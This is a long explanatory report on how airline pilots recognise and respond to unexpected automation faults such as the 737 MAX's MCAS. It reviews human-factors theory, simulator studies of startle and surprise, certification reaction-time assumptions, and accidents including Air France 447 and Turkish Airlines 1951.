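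A continuous trim runaway also has reliable cues. In older aircraft it typically began when a switch or solenoid stuck after the pilot had trimmed. The trim kept moving steadily in the same direction after the pilot released the switch, usually with nothing else wrong. René van Paassen, an aerospace engineer at Delft University of Technology, saw this several times in videos of test flights in a Swearingen Metro, a small turboprop. The pilots were used to it and quickly pulled the circuit breaker, cycled the trim switches and pushed the breaker back in. The fault has become rare, so pilots of newer aircraft seldom get that practice. Whether they would recognise it as quickly depends on their training.

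The hardest case is an unfamiliar automatic function that acts intermittently on false data, as MCAS did. The nose-down trim returned regularly, which was arguably a reliable cue, and a pilot who had met the pattern a dozen times would probably have recognised it by the second burst. But airline pilots had never practised responding to it, and the feedback was misleading because each correction seemed to work. Even pilots with many flying hours therefore had no relevant experience on which to base an intuition.

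### Knowing a procedure and knowing when to start it

Boeing's assumption did not strictly require pilots to understand MCAS. It required them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and carry out the memory items. A distinction made by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, helps to show where this could go wrong. He divided skilled work into three levels:

- **Skill-based behaviour** runs smoothly without conscious attention, like keeping the wings level by hand.
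- **Rule-based behaviour** follows a stored procedure that a familiar situation sets off, like a memory item.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** takes over when no rule fits. The person works out a plan from an understanding of how the system functions, and tests it mentally or by trial and error.

People use the same information differently at each level. A pilot may treat a turning trim wheel as a sign to start a procedure, or as evidence for working out what the trim system is doing. Rasmussen thought it was difficult to move from the first use to the second, and illustrated this with testimony from operators about the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. One operator told Congress that the crew had considered several procedures and were still trying to determine which one to follow. No written procedure covered what was happening.

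Van Paassen and colleagues used Rasmussen's levels to explain why the MAX crews did not promptly apply the runaway stabilizer procedure. They assume that the pilots knew the memory items. Carrying out those items is rule-based, but pilots must first perceive the condition that calls for them, and in Rasmussen's scheme that perception is a skill. Pilots acquire it by encountering the pattern in realistic surroundings, not by reading the condition in a checklist.

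The checklist's condition for using the procedure was that uncommanded stabilizer movement "occurs continuously". Both parts of this condition were hard to apply. The speed trim function routinely moved the stabilizer without a pilot's command, and a KLM pilot who co-wrote the paper had found some of these movements counter-intuitive in normal flying. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts rather than continuously, against the direction of the pilot's own corrections. According to the paper, the condition was, strictly speaking, never met.

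Without a familiar sign, the pilots had to work at the knowledge-based level, which is slow and prone to error, while several other warnings required their own checklists. Van Paassen and colleagues suggest that the extra pilot on the flight to Jakarta, who wasn't flying the aircraft, may have had time to identify the trim as the largest threat.

The paper reinterprets accident reports and does not test its explanation on other pilots. The explanation fits Lion Air 610 better than Ethiopian 302, whose first officer did call for the cutout switches. But the Ethiopian crew had read a description of the fault and still took about 35 seconds to make that call, which is more like reasoning than recognition. The paper's most useful point, which applies to both flights, is that Boeing may have been right that pilots could perform the procedure but had not established that they would recognise when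 to begin it.

### Startle, surprise and the wrong frame

The pilots discussed so far have been calm. Startle and surprise are different reactions, though accident reports often mention them together. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, describes startle as a fast bodily response to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. It begins within 10 to 20 milliseconds, when the person blinks, tenses the neck and stops what they were doing. Surprise is slower and comes from an event that the person cannot immediately explain.

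Startle and surprise can each happen without the other. Lightning in a thunderstorm may startle a pilot who fully expects it, whereas an autopilot that quietly turns the wrong way is surprising but not startling. *Startle Reflex*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes surprise as common and the startle reflex as rare. Surprise is also the more direct problem for diagnosis, because it lasts until the pilot finds an explanation.

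Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how pilots handle surprise. It is based on frames, which are sets of expectations, rules and responses learned for a certain kind of situation. The active frame guides what the pilot pays attention to and how they interpret it. The pilot is surprised when something does not fit the frame, and must then adjust it or replace it with another, which the researchers call reframing.

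Suppose a pilot believes that one airspeed sensor has failed. The pilot will then focus on the other speed indications. A turning trim wheel doesn't contradict this belief, because the wheel often turns in normal flight. Then the nose drops hard, and the pilot needs a single explanation for the false airspeed, the stall warning and the nose-down trim. A pilot who knows that one angle-of-attack sensor affects all three may find it, but any other pilot has to work out the connection or treat the symptoms as separate faults.

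Stress makes reframing harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that a frame normally guides a pilot's attention, but does so less well under stress. Cues that would be obvious in the right frame go unnoticed or seem to mean something else, and the pilot may act haphazardly or freeze. Failing to make sense of the situation adds to the stress, which makes the next attempt even harder. The researchers call this spiral a "brain stall".

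Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) write in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* that stress may also narrow attention. Their experiment complicates the model, however, because pilots processed information more slowly when they were more startled, but not significantly more slowly when they were more surprised. They measured processing speed with a secondary listening task, which differs from finding the cause of a fault.

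Landman attributes the confusion mainly to having the wrong frame, and not necessarily to acute stress. If that is right, even a calm pilot who lacks a suitable frame has to build one before diagnosing the fault, which will probably take longer than the seconds the designer allowed.

### Why automation makes recognition harder

Pilots acquire frames and patterns by handling things themselves, and automation now does much of that handling for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this central to her famous argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants but includes some examples from cockpits. Her argument depends on three premises.

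Bainbridge's argument has three premises. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including dealing with whatever happens when the automation fails. Skill and knowledge develop through use and fade without it. Good automation rarely needs anyone to step in. Together, these premises imply that the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is to take over. Taking over is also likely to require more skill than ordinary operation, because by then something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

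She added that operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has been watching an automatic system and must suddenly act has minimal information to use. The automation may also have masked the early symptoms of the fault.

Bainbridge's premise that skills fade is the easiest to challenge for airlines, because pilots rehearse emergencies that they may never meet in service. This rehearsal answers much of her argument when the fault is an engine failure, but not when the fault is one nobody has foreseen, because instructors cannot simulate a fault they do not know about. Bainbridge thought that training for unforeseen faults had to teach general strategies instead of specific responses, and she saw an irony in drilling operators to follow instructions and then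 relying on their intelligence.

Even a pilot who, unlike Bainbridge's operator, is in good practice may be baffled by automation that is working as its designers intended. Researchers call this an automation surprise, and Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings published an influential account of it in 1997. As *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) summarises it, automated systems have become more complex and acquired many modes, which can make it less clear to pilots how the aircraft is being flown. For example, an autopilot might hold a fixed rate of climb in one mode, and in another hold a fixed airspeed and let the rate of climb vary. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode will predict the wrong behaviour and notice only when the aircraft does something else.

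The argument applies only if the automation is both complex and hard to observe. Complexity alone would not surprise a pilot who could always see what the system was doing and what it would do next, and a hidden function would cause little trouble if it only ever did one simple thing. When both conditions hold, the pilot lacks the reliable cues that Kahneman and Klein require, and more years flying the aircraft may not provide them. Most automation surprises have no serious consequences, so a pilot can also hold a mistaken idea of the system for a long time without being corrected.

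### Does the pilot need to know the cause?

A defender of the designers could accept all this and still argue that pilots often don't need to diagnose the fault. After an uncommanded roll, for example, the pilot can level the wings and let mechanics find the cause later. Bainbridge herself distinguished stabilising a process, which takes manual skill, from diagnosing the fault. In Rasmussen's terms, countering a fault's effect can remain skill-based, the fastest level and the one pilots practise whenever they fly by hand.

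Pilots can respond safely to many faults without knowing the cause, and this was true of some faults that ended in disaster. SKYbrary describes an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009 that briefly lost its autopilot, autothrust and all three airspeed indications when ice blocked the probes. The pilot flying only had to maintain the aircraft's existing stable pitch attitude, but he made a large nose-up input and the aircraft stalled. He did not need to know about the ice, but he did need to know that holding the attitude was enough.

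The reply is weaker when the fault affects the information the pilot uses to counter it. In another of SKYbrary's cases, one of the two main flight displays failed on a Bombardier CRJ200 over northern Sweden at night in 2016. The other display and the standby horizon were working and agreed with each other. To fly level, the pilots had to work out which display was wrong, which is itself a small diagnosis. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after the first false indication.

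An intuitive response also fails when the effect keeps coming back. According to van Paassen and colleagues, Boeing's official view was that pilots would handle any MCAS malfunction like a normal trim malfunction. This was reasonable for a single movement of the stabilizer but not for repeated commands. To stop repeated commands, pilots had to use the cutout switches, and to choose those they had to identify the trim system as the source. The diagnosis only had to be precise enough to select the right procedure, so pilots did not need to work out that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed.

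Countering the effect is most valuable when it gives the crew time to make that diagnosis. Bainbridge thought operators could "buy time" with thoroughly practised manual responses if they rehearsed often on a realistic simulator and designers understood the possible failures well enough to cover every category. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. The contrast is often fair at cruising height, where a crew may have minutes to experiment. But both MAX accidents began shortly after take-off, when an aircraft has far less height to lose while the pilots work out what is wrong.

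## How do pilots respond to unexpected faults in simulator experiments?

Accident investigators see how one crew responded to one fault, usually only when the flight ended badly. In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same fault, warn some of them beforehand and time their responses. They can also look for where a response goes wrong. A pilot may be slow to notice that something has happened, settle on the wrong cause, or know what to do but do it badly. Most experiments measure only one or two of these problems, and few involve a fault in the automation.

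### Practised events without a warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested working airline pilots on familiar abnormal events, both as the pilots had practised them and in forms they did not expect. According to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, the pilots responded more slowly to the unexpected versions and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. GAMA says the Joint Authorities Technical Review cited this NASA study to challenge the FAA's response times. Casner and his colleagues did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots.

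Landman's stall experiment tested the same pilots with and without warning. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, practised stall recoveries in a motion simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO. Each then faced the same stall twice, caused by a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up. Before one stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen as he crossed a landmark. Before the other, they led him to believe that the session had moved on to sensory illusions, and they asked him to look down and rate how sick he felt just as the wind changed. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

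Pilots took 2.0 seconds on average to make their first control response when they expected the stall, and 4.1 seconds when it surprised them. Part of that difference must come from looking away from the instruments, so it overstates the effect of surprise alone. Pilots also recovered less well when surprised. The FAA's recovery procedure gives priority to pushing the nose down, and 16 of the 20 pilots began that way when they expected the stall, but only six did when surprised. The researchers scored four such steps, and 14 pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, while none met more.

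Every pilot nevertheless recovered safely, and the surprised pilots lost only about 185 feet more height on average. The experiment mainly measured how well pilots carried out the recovery, because pilots who had just practised stall recoveries had little to diagnose. Even so, one said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch". More thorough training might have helped them, as several had not followed the procedure well even when they expected the stall. None of the 20 pilots noticed that the trim had moved. The simulator's trim wheels were silent, which made the movement harder to detect, but Boeing had counted on pilots noticing a similar movement.

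Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, tested students and then general aviation pilots on expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls in a simulator without motion. Participants performed worse when the events were unexpected. The pilots' eye movements suggested that their attention had narrowed after the unexpected engine failure and that they had not recognised what was happening during the unexpected stall. Pilots with higher heart rates or wider pupils did not perform worse, so stress alone does not explain the result.

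### How much does startle slow a pilot down?

Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, startled 18 qualified Boeing 737 pilots during a simulated instrument approach. About a third showed considerable cognitive impairment, and the rest coped better. A designer who looked only at the average response would miss that split. The experiment measured how much the shock disrupted the pilots, but did not require them to diagnose a fault.

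Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They recruited 26 professional pilots, whose experience ranged from 280 to 25,500 flying hours. Each pilot flew eight short flights alone in a motion simulator at Delft University of Technology, using a model of a light twin-engined aircraft. Two flights were uneventful. On the other six, one of the following happened:

- an engine failed;
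- a flap stayed up on one side;
- cargo slid towards the tail;
- lightning struck;
- the main flight display went black;
- a bird hit the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a false stall warning.

While flying, the pilots heard a number between zero and nine every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared each pilot's response speed with a baseline measured on the runway. Slower responses meant the pilot had less attention to spare. After each flight, the pilot filled in questionnaires that measured startle and surprise on scales from one to five.

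Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each additional point on the startle score, after adjustment for differences between pilots and between scenarios. For each additional point on the surprise score, they answered two milliseconds more slowly, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Neither score had a significant effect on accuracy.

The startle effect is real but small. Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would slow an answer by about a fifth of a second. Startle might delay a real decision by more, because choosing a checklist is much harder than choosing between one click and two. But slower processing of this kind seems unlikely to explain delays of 10 or 20 seconds.

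The event itself mattered more than how startled or surprised the pilots were. Even after the researchers allowed for both reactions, the engine failure slowed answers by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off. Lightning scored highest for startle, but its effect passed quickly. The three events in which pilots had to intervene to keep control slowed their answers throughout the 28 seconds of measurement. Flying the aircraft probably took up more attention than the shock did, but the researchers could not fully separate the two because every pilot had to intervene in the same three scenarios.

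The false stall warning is the scenario most relevant to the 737 MAX, whose crews also had a stick shaker triggered by a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The pilots in the experiment could safely ignore the warning, but they still answered about 0.29 seconds later than on the runway, compared with 0.13 seconds during a normal take-off. They remained slow for as long as the researchers measured. The continuing noise may have contributed to the delay.

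Surprise may still be harmful, even though the experiment found no effect for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events were too simple to require much rethinking. A pilot whose display goes black can see what has failed and look at the backup. Pilots answered more slowly in the more surprising scenarios, but these also tended to be more startling, and eight scenarios are too few to separate the effects of surprise and startle. The reaction times also included only correct answers, so the average left out the most disruptive moments, when a pilot was too busy to answer at all.

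Other recent results are mixed. In a simulated flight task, Duchevet, Imbert and colleagues (2025) likewise found that startle impaired performance and that surprise had no distinct effect. Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) found that startle did not impair people doing a single laboratory task, and slightly improved their performance when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues think people in a laboratory may recover quickly because nothing threatens them. That is plausible, but the Delft simulator posed no danger either.

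### When the autopilot is at fault

*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reports two FAA studies that, unlike these experiments, tested how pilots dealt with a malfunctioning autopilot. The first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24, with some taking part in both. All could fly on instruments and had used autopilots. The simulator, which did not move, represented a Piper Malibu, a small single-engined aircraft. The researchers told the pilots that the research was about how people use autopilots in routine flying, then gave each pilot four faults during a flight of a little over an hour.

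The table gives the time from the start of six of these faults until the pilot did what was needed.

| Fault | What the pilot needed to do | Median (seconds) | Average (seconds) | Slowest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees per second | Disconnect the autopilot | 3.1 | 7.3 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft rolls at 6 degrees per second | Disconnect the autopilot | 8.5 | 16.5 | 107.1 |
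| Nose drifts down at 0.2 degrees per second | Disconnect the autopilot | 15.4 | 24.8 | 73.7 |
| Trim runs away nose-down | Pull the trim circuit breaker | 16.1 | 36.4 | 160.0 |
| Trim runs away nose-up | Pull the trim circuit breaker | 23.5 | 35.4 | 109.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it | Identify the failed instrument | 39.6 | 58.8 | 264.6 |

Pilots dealt fastest with the most violent fault, a roll of 12 to 15 degrees per second. Every pilot responded within five seconds, and about 90 percent within 4.5, but one left the autopilot connected for almost 43 seconds. Pilots took much longer to deal with the subtler faults. When the nose drifted slowly upward, three pilots never diagnosed the problem and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still engaged.

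Some of the delay was deliberate. When the aircraft rolled at six degrees per second, 18 of the 29 pilots disconnected the autopilot as their first significant action, after 5.9 seconds on average. Ten others overrode it while it was still connected, and took 26 seconds on average. In interviews, several pilots said they preferred to fly through a fault, or at least a mild one, while working out what was wrong. They could have sensible reasons for this, since some organisations teach pilots to work with an autopilot that is misbehaving mildly, and an owner who can describe the fault to a mechanic may save money on the repair.

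Another fault was a slow roll caused by a bad sensor. The pilots who overrode the autopilot had nearly twice as many hours of recent instruction and instrument practice as those who disconnected it at once, and many of those who overrode it flew as part of their jobs. A designer who expects pilots to disconnect a faulty system immediately is therefore assuming both that they will react quickly and that they will choose to disconnect it, and well-practised pilots may be the ones who override it instead.

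### The trim runaway

The runaway trim fault most resembled MCAS, because the obvious first response did not solve the problem. A pilot could interrupt the trim by holding down the autopilot disconnect switch, but had to pull the trim circuit breaker to stop it permanently. In the nose-up version, pilots took their first action after about ten seconds on average, usually by disconnecting the autopilot. They pulled the circuit breaker about 25 seconds after that. The best response was to hold the switch down and then pull the breaker, but only three of the 25 pilots with usable results did this.

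That gap of about 25 seconds is the closest these experiments come to measuring diagnosis, although it also includes the time pilots spent finding the breaker. The total of about 35 seconds matches the time the Ethiopian crew needed to reach the cutout switches. The aircraft, training and warnings were too different for the match to mean much, but in both cases pilots did something sensible early and found the complete remedy much later.

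Most of the pilots had the relevant knowledge. In the interviews, 22 already knew that a runaway trim motor and the autopilot could work against each other, and four others understood this immediately. This supports van Paassen's distinction between knowing a procedure and recognising when to start it. The trim fault also came with a warning light and a steady tone, but two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

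The delays in the first study were mostly harmless. Only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank, and Beringer and Harris judged their chosen faults to be fairly conservative. In the second study, they therefore made the trim run nose-down and used the faster roll. They concluded from the two studies that poor responses to some of these faults could, in a significant percentage of cases, lead to a large loss of height, structural damage or the destruction of the aircraft.

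### Faults that pilots overlook or misread

Pilots can take minutes to notice a failure that gives no obvious warning. In *General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System* (2002), Roy and Beringer tested 41 pilots in real aircraft, which makes the study a useful check on the simulator work. The pilots wore hoods that blocked their view outside, as if they were in cloud. An evaluator in the cockpit then secretly switched off the supply to the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, and in most groups also disabled the heading instrument. The autopilot was off throughout.

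The 25 pilots in Piper Archers took 6.9 minutes on average to say that something was wrong. The 16 pilots in Beechcraft Bonanzas, a more complex aircraft, took 4.6 minutes when they lost only the attitude indicator and 2.6 minutes when they also lost the heading instrument, because the heading instrument displayed a warning flag. These times are not directly comparable with a four-second limit, because the clock started when the evaluator cut the supply, before the instruments had visibly failed, and stopped only when the pilot spoke.

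The Bonanza pilots who lost both instruments recognised the failure fastest but flew worst afterwards. The evaluator had to take control from four of them, two of whom were experienced in the type. Recognising a fault early helps only if the pilot can then fly with the instruments that still work. Warning lights also helped little, as only one of the Archer pilots who had a light for this failure noticed it. According to GAMA, the Joint Authorities Technical Review drew on both FAA reports and a third, AM-05/23, for its evidence about general aviation pilots.

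Airline crews can notice a problem at once and still choose the wrong procedure. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) described the first results of MAN4GEN, an EU-funded research project. The crews flew a Boeing 747 simulator in Amsterdam or an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. After the crew abandoned an approach, air traffic control gave them a new heading. The pilot dialled it in, but nothing happened because the autopilot's heading function had failed. As soon as the pilot switched the autopilot off to turn by hand, birds hit the engines. In the 747, one engine failed and two others surged (the airflow through them became unstable). Reducing power would have stopped the surging.

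Two-thirds of the 747 crews carried out the procedure for several failed engines instead of the one for surging engines, probably because they misdiagnosed the fault. Most of the A320 crews identified the trouble in both engines but did not carry out the matching procedure, and only three of the eight crews stabilised the engines. Two flew the rest of the flight with the engines at idle. All the crews in both simulators landed.

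Sunjoo Advani, an aerospace engineer on the project, said the team had expected the scenario to be "a piece of cake" for the crews. The results were preliminary, and no crews flew the scenario with advance warning, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty came from surprise. Most of the reported errors concerned the bird strike. The crews coped with the automation fault, which they could solve by taking over and turning the aircraft.

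### Does experience help?

There is only weak evidence that surprise fades with experience, so designers may not be able to expect more from airline captains than from recent graduates. In a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, Chen (2025) pooled data from 89 airline pilots in four simulator studies, including the 20 from the stall experiment. Pilots with more flying hours were not significantly less startled, surprised, stressed or busy than those with fewer. Pilots who were generally more anxious did report more stress, with a modest correlation of 0.33.

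Chen's dissertation covers only what pilots said they felt, because the scenarios were too different to compare how well they flew. The four studies also used simple, unvalidated rating scales for startle and surprise, so they may have missed a small effect of experience on either.

A surprised pilot does not necessarily perform badly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pilots were no less surprised, but the events slowed their answers less, with a correlation of −0.6 between flying hours and delay. Their experience may have left them with more attention to spare. However, Kinney found no significant differences in performance between students, private pilots and commercial pilots.

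Experience of the particular fault may matter more than total hours. For three of the four faults in their first study, Beringer and Harris found that pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure responded faster, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise would predict this. Designers can't count on such experience for a new function, because no line pilot has seen it fail.

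### How do the results compare with four seconds?

The four-second assumption is best supported for violent, obvious faults. In the FAA study, pilots facing the fastest roll first responded after 3.2 seconds on average. They were general aviation pilots flying alone, so an airline crew might well respond faster. A designer could reasonably argue from this result that four seconds is realistic for a typical pilot when a control suddenly moves to its limit.

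Four seconds is less realistic for the slowest pilots. In Landman's stall experiment, the surprised pilots averaged 4.1 seconds. If their times followed a normal distribution, slightly more than half would have taken longer than four seconds, and one in 20 longer than about 5.9. Haworth and colleagues wanted designers to use the slow end of the range. Even 5.9 seconds may be optimistic, because these pilots had practised the same recovery earlier in the session.

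For the roll at six degrees per second, Beringer and Harris calculated that a limit of nine seconds would be long enough for 90 percent of their pilots. That percentage seems to include only the pilots who disconnected the autopilot immediately. The median for all pilots was 8.5 seconds, so a nine-second limit would cover little more than half the sample. Beringer and Harris recommended lengthening the test delay until it covered at least three-quarters of pilots.

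They also tested whether pilots respond faster on approach, as the FAA assumes when it allows a shorter reaction time there. Some pilots faced the nose-up trim runaway during an approach and others during a climb, and their average response times did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result does not support cutting the reaction time from three seconds to one.

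A late response is more dangerous when the fault develops quickly. An aircraft rolling at five degrees per second takes 12 seconds to reach a 60-degree bank, which would have been long enough for most of the pilots who disconnected at once. At 15 degrees per second, it takes four seconds. The four-second response time is therefore most realistic for violent faults, which also leave pilots the least time to spare. For slow faults, pilots need much longer than four seconds but often have it. The dangerous faults are those that are hard to identify and still develop quickly, as repeated MCAS commands did. No experiment described here reproduced such a fault.

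The origin of the three-second reaction time is uncertain, but Beringer and Harris mention a suggestion that it came from airline pilots' responses in a 1960s study at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. If so, the figure is based on some evidence, but from pilots who flew with much simpler automation.

### Do simulators make pilots look better or worse?

People who volunteer for a simulator study usually expect something to go wrong. Researchers try to hide what is coming, but the pilots in the FAA autopilot studies must have become suspicious after the first fault or two. In the newest Delft experiment, a recorded voice announced each round of numbers shortly before the event. The researchers added rounds without an event so that pilots would not learn to expect one whenever they heard the voice. Line pilots get no such hints on ordinary flights, so they probably recognise faults more slowly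 than these experiments suggest.

Other features of simulators make pilots look worse. Many simulators have no motion, which removes a cue that helps pilots notice a roll. The Delft and FAA pilots flew alone, without a colleague to watch the instruments or read a checklist, and many of the Delft pilots had little experience of light twins. Before the real-aircraft tests of instrument failure, other researchers ran a similar scenario in motionless simulators, and pilots lost control on two-thirds of 24 flights. In the air, only four of 41 pilots lost control. The aircraft types differed, so the simulators don't explain the whole gap, but AOPA's *Joint ASF/FAA study finds pilots with proper training better able to cope* attributes at least some of it to the extra physical sensations of real flight.

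These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The small samples are a more definite problem. All 20 pilots in the stall experiment recovered, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. A single-sensor design like the one on the 737 MAX would need a pilot failure rate of about one in 10,000. Showing that directly with 95 percent confidence would require testing about 30,000 crews without a failure. Simulator experiments can therefore disprove an assumption about pilots, sometimes with only a few participants, but they cannot confirm one to the standard that certification demands of hardware.

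More tests of faulty automation would still help, because the best figures come from small-aircraft autopilots of the 1990s. One practical obstacle is that training simulators generally let an instructor switch the automation on or off but are not programmed to make it deviate slightly, as Advani told a training conference, according to Rosenkrans. Crews therefore seldom see in training the subtle faults that take longest to diagnose.

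## What do other accidents and reports from airline pilots add?

Three earlier accidents suggest that the problem is wider than MCAS. In each, a false measurement disrupted the automation or the displays, and the pilots did not work out what had happened in time. Other designers may therefore need to reconsider their assumptions about pilots, even if Boeing fixes MCAS.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 mentioned earlier, which stalled after ice blocked its airspeed probes, was Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On 1 June 2009 it was cruising at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

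The pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected, that the aircraft was rolling and that the speed on the left display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. A central screen listed other effects, including the loss of automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. According to the BEA, the flight control computers had changed mode because they detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, but no message on the screen identified the speed measurements as the problem. The pilots had to infer the problem from its effects, even though the computers had already detected it.

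Within about ten seconds, both pilots had remarked that something was wrong with the speed readings. But neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which both had practised in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise the speeds had disagreed without any alert messages, so the real fault looked different from the one they had learned.

Meanwhile, the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly safely. The left speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, so part of the original fault had cleared before the crew lost control. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had already been sounding for most of the time until then, and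 the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed became too low for the system to use, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The BEA found that the safety model was based on the assumption that pilots would stabilise the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the loss of airspeed readings. On flight 447, the second pilot began looking for the cause while the aircraft was still climbing, and reading the messages took attention away from the flight path. Trying to diagnose a fault can therefore make things worse if nobody is flying the aircraft properly.

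The BEA also looked at other flights that had lost their speed indications in cruise. None of the crews applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The Air France pilots were therefore fairly typical in failing to link the symptoms to the procedure. Their sustained nose-up input was harder to explain, and the BEA could only suggest several possible reasons for it.

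### Turkish Airlines 1951

Three months earlier, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 had crashed on approach to Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) is the fullest account. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by reflecting radio signals off the ground. The left-hand one read minus eight feet while the aircraft was still in the air. The autothrottle used that reading, switched to a mode meant for the last moments of landing and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and kept raising the nose to hold the approach path as the speed fell.

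The crew had several clues. The captain's display showed the false height, the word RETARD appeared on both main displays, and the landing gear warning had sounded repeatedly. A third pilot, who was observing because the first officer was still in training, remarked that the radio altimeter had failed. But to explain the thrust, the crew needed to know that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have known this, because neither their manuals nor their training covered it.

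The approach also hid the fault. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal path, so the pilots wanted to lose height and speed, and they expected idle thrust. About 100 seconds passed between the start of the descent and the stall warning. For the first 75, the aircraft flew roughly as they had commanded. During the last 25, while they were busy with the landing checklist, the speed fell below the value they had selected.

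The pilots could have survived without understanding the altimeter. A pilot who noticed the low speed could have taken over the throttles, and the airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not ready to land. The Board criticised the crew on both points. When the stall warning started at 460 feet, the first officer made the obvious response and pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back as the captain took control. The pilots applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. In later simulator tests, normal recovery techniques worked only within about five seconds of the warning.

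Boeing had considered this fault five years before the accident. In 2004, its safety review board discussed two flights on which the autothrottle had gone into the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because it judged that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. Boeing had therefore made the same kind of assumption about how pilots would respond well before the MAX entered service.

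### West Air Sweden

The third case is the Bombardier CRJ200 mentioned earlier, which crashed in northern Sweden on 8 January 2016 while carrying mail. A failed inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's attitude, made the captain's display show the nose rising rapidly when it was not. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain's surprised reaction led to the loss of control.

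SHK's *Final report RL 2016:11e* (2016) describes how two of the three attitude instruments still agreed, so the pilots could in principle have easily identified the faulty one by comparing all three. But they did not immediately tell each other what they saw, and their later conversation was mostly about which way to turn. The displays could show a caution when their attitudes disagreed, but they removed it once the indicated attitude became extreme. The simulator in which the crew had trained did not remove it.

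The crew had much less useful time than the 80 seconds before impact. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed after 17 seconds.

SHK, the Swedish investigation authority, attributed the West Atlantic Sweden accident to inadequate operational preparation for "a failure in a redundant system". AeroInside's *West Atlantic Sweden CRJ2 near Akkajaure on Jan 8th 2016* (2016) reproduces SHK's contributing factors, which include poor guidance from the instruments and the lack of an effective way for pilots to communicate in an emergency.

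### Why could the Qantas 32 crew cope?

The three crews all had more than four seconds to respond, and each faced one underlying fault, whereas the crew of Qantas flight 32 faced many. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart as they climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged about 650 wires, and the pilots heard two loud bangs before the alert screen filled with messages, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) credits the crew with completing the required actions for many system failures and returning safely.

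The most important difference was probably that the damaged aircraft remained controllable. Nothing kept forcing it off its path, so the pilots could hold near Singapore and spend about 50 minutes working through the messages, which identified failed systems and led the crew to procedures. The crew had a lot to check, but they could keep the aircraft in the air without first discovering a hidden connection.

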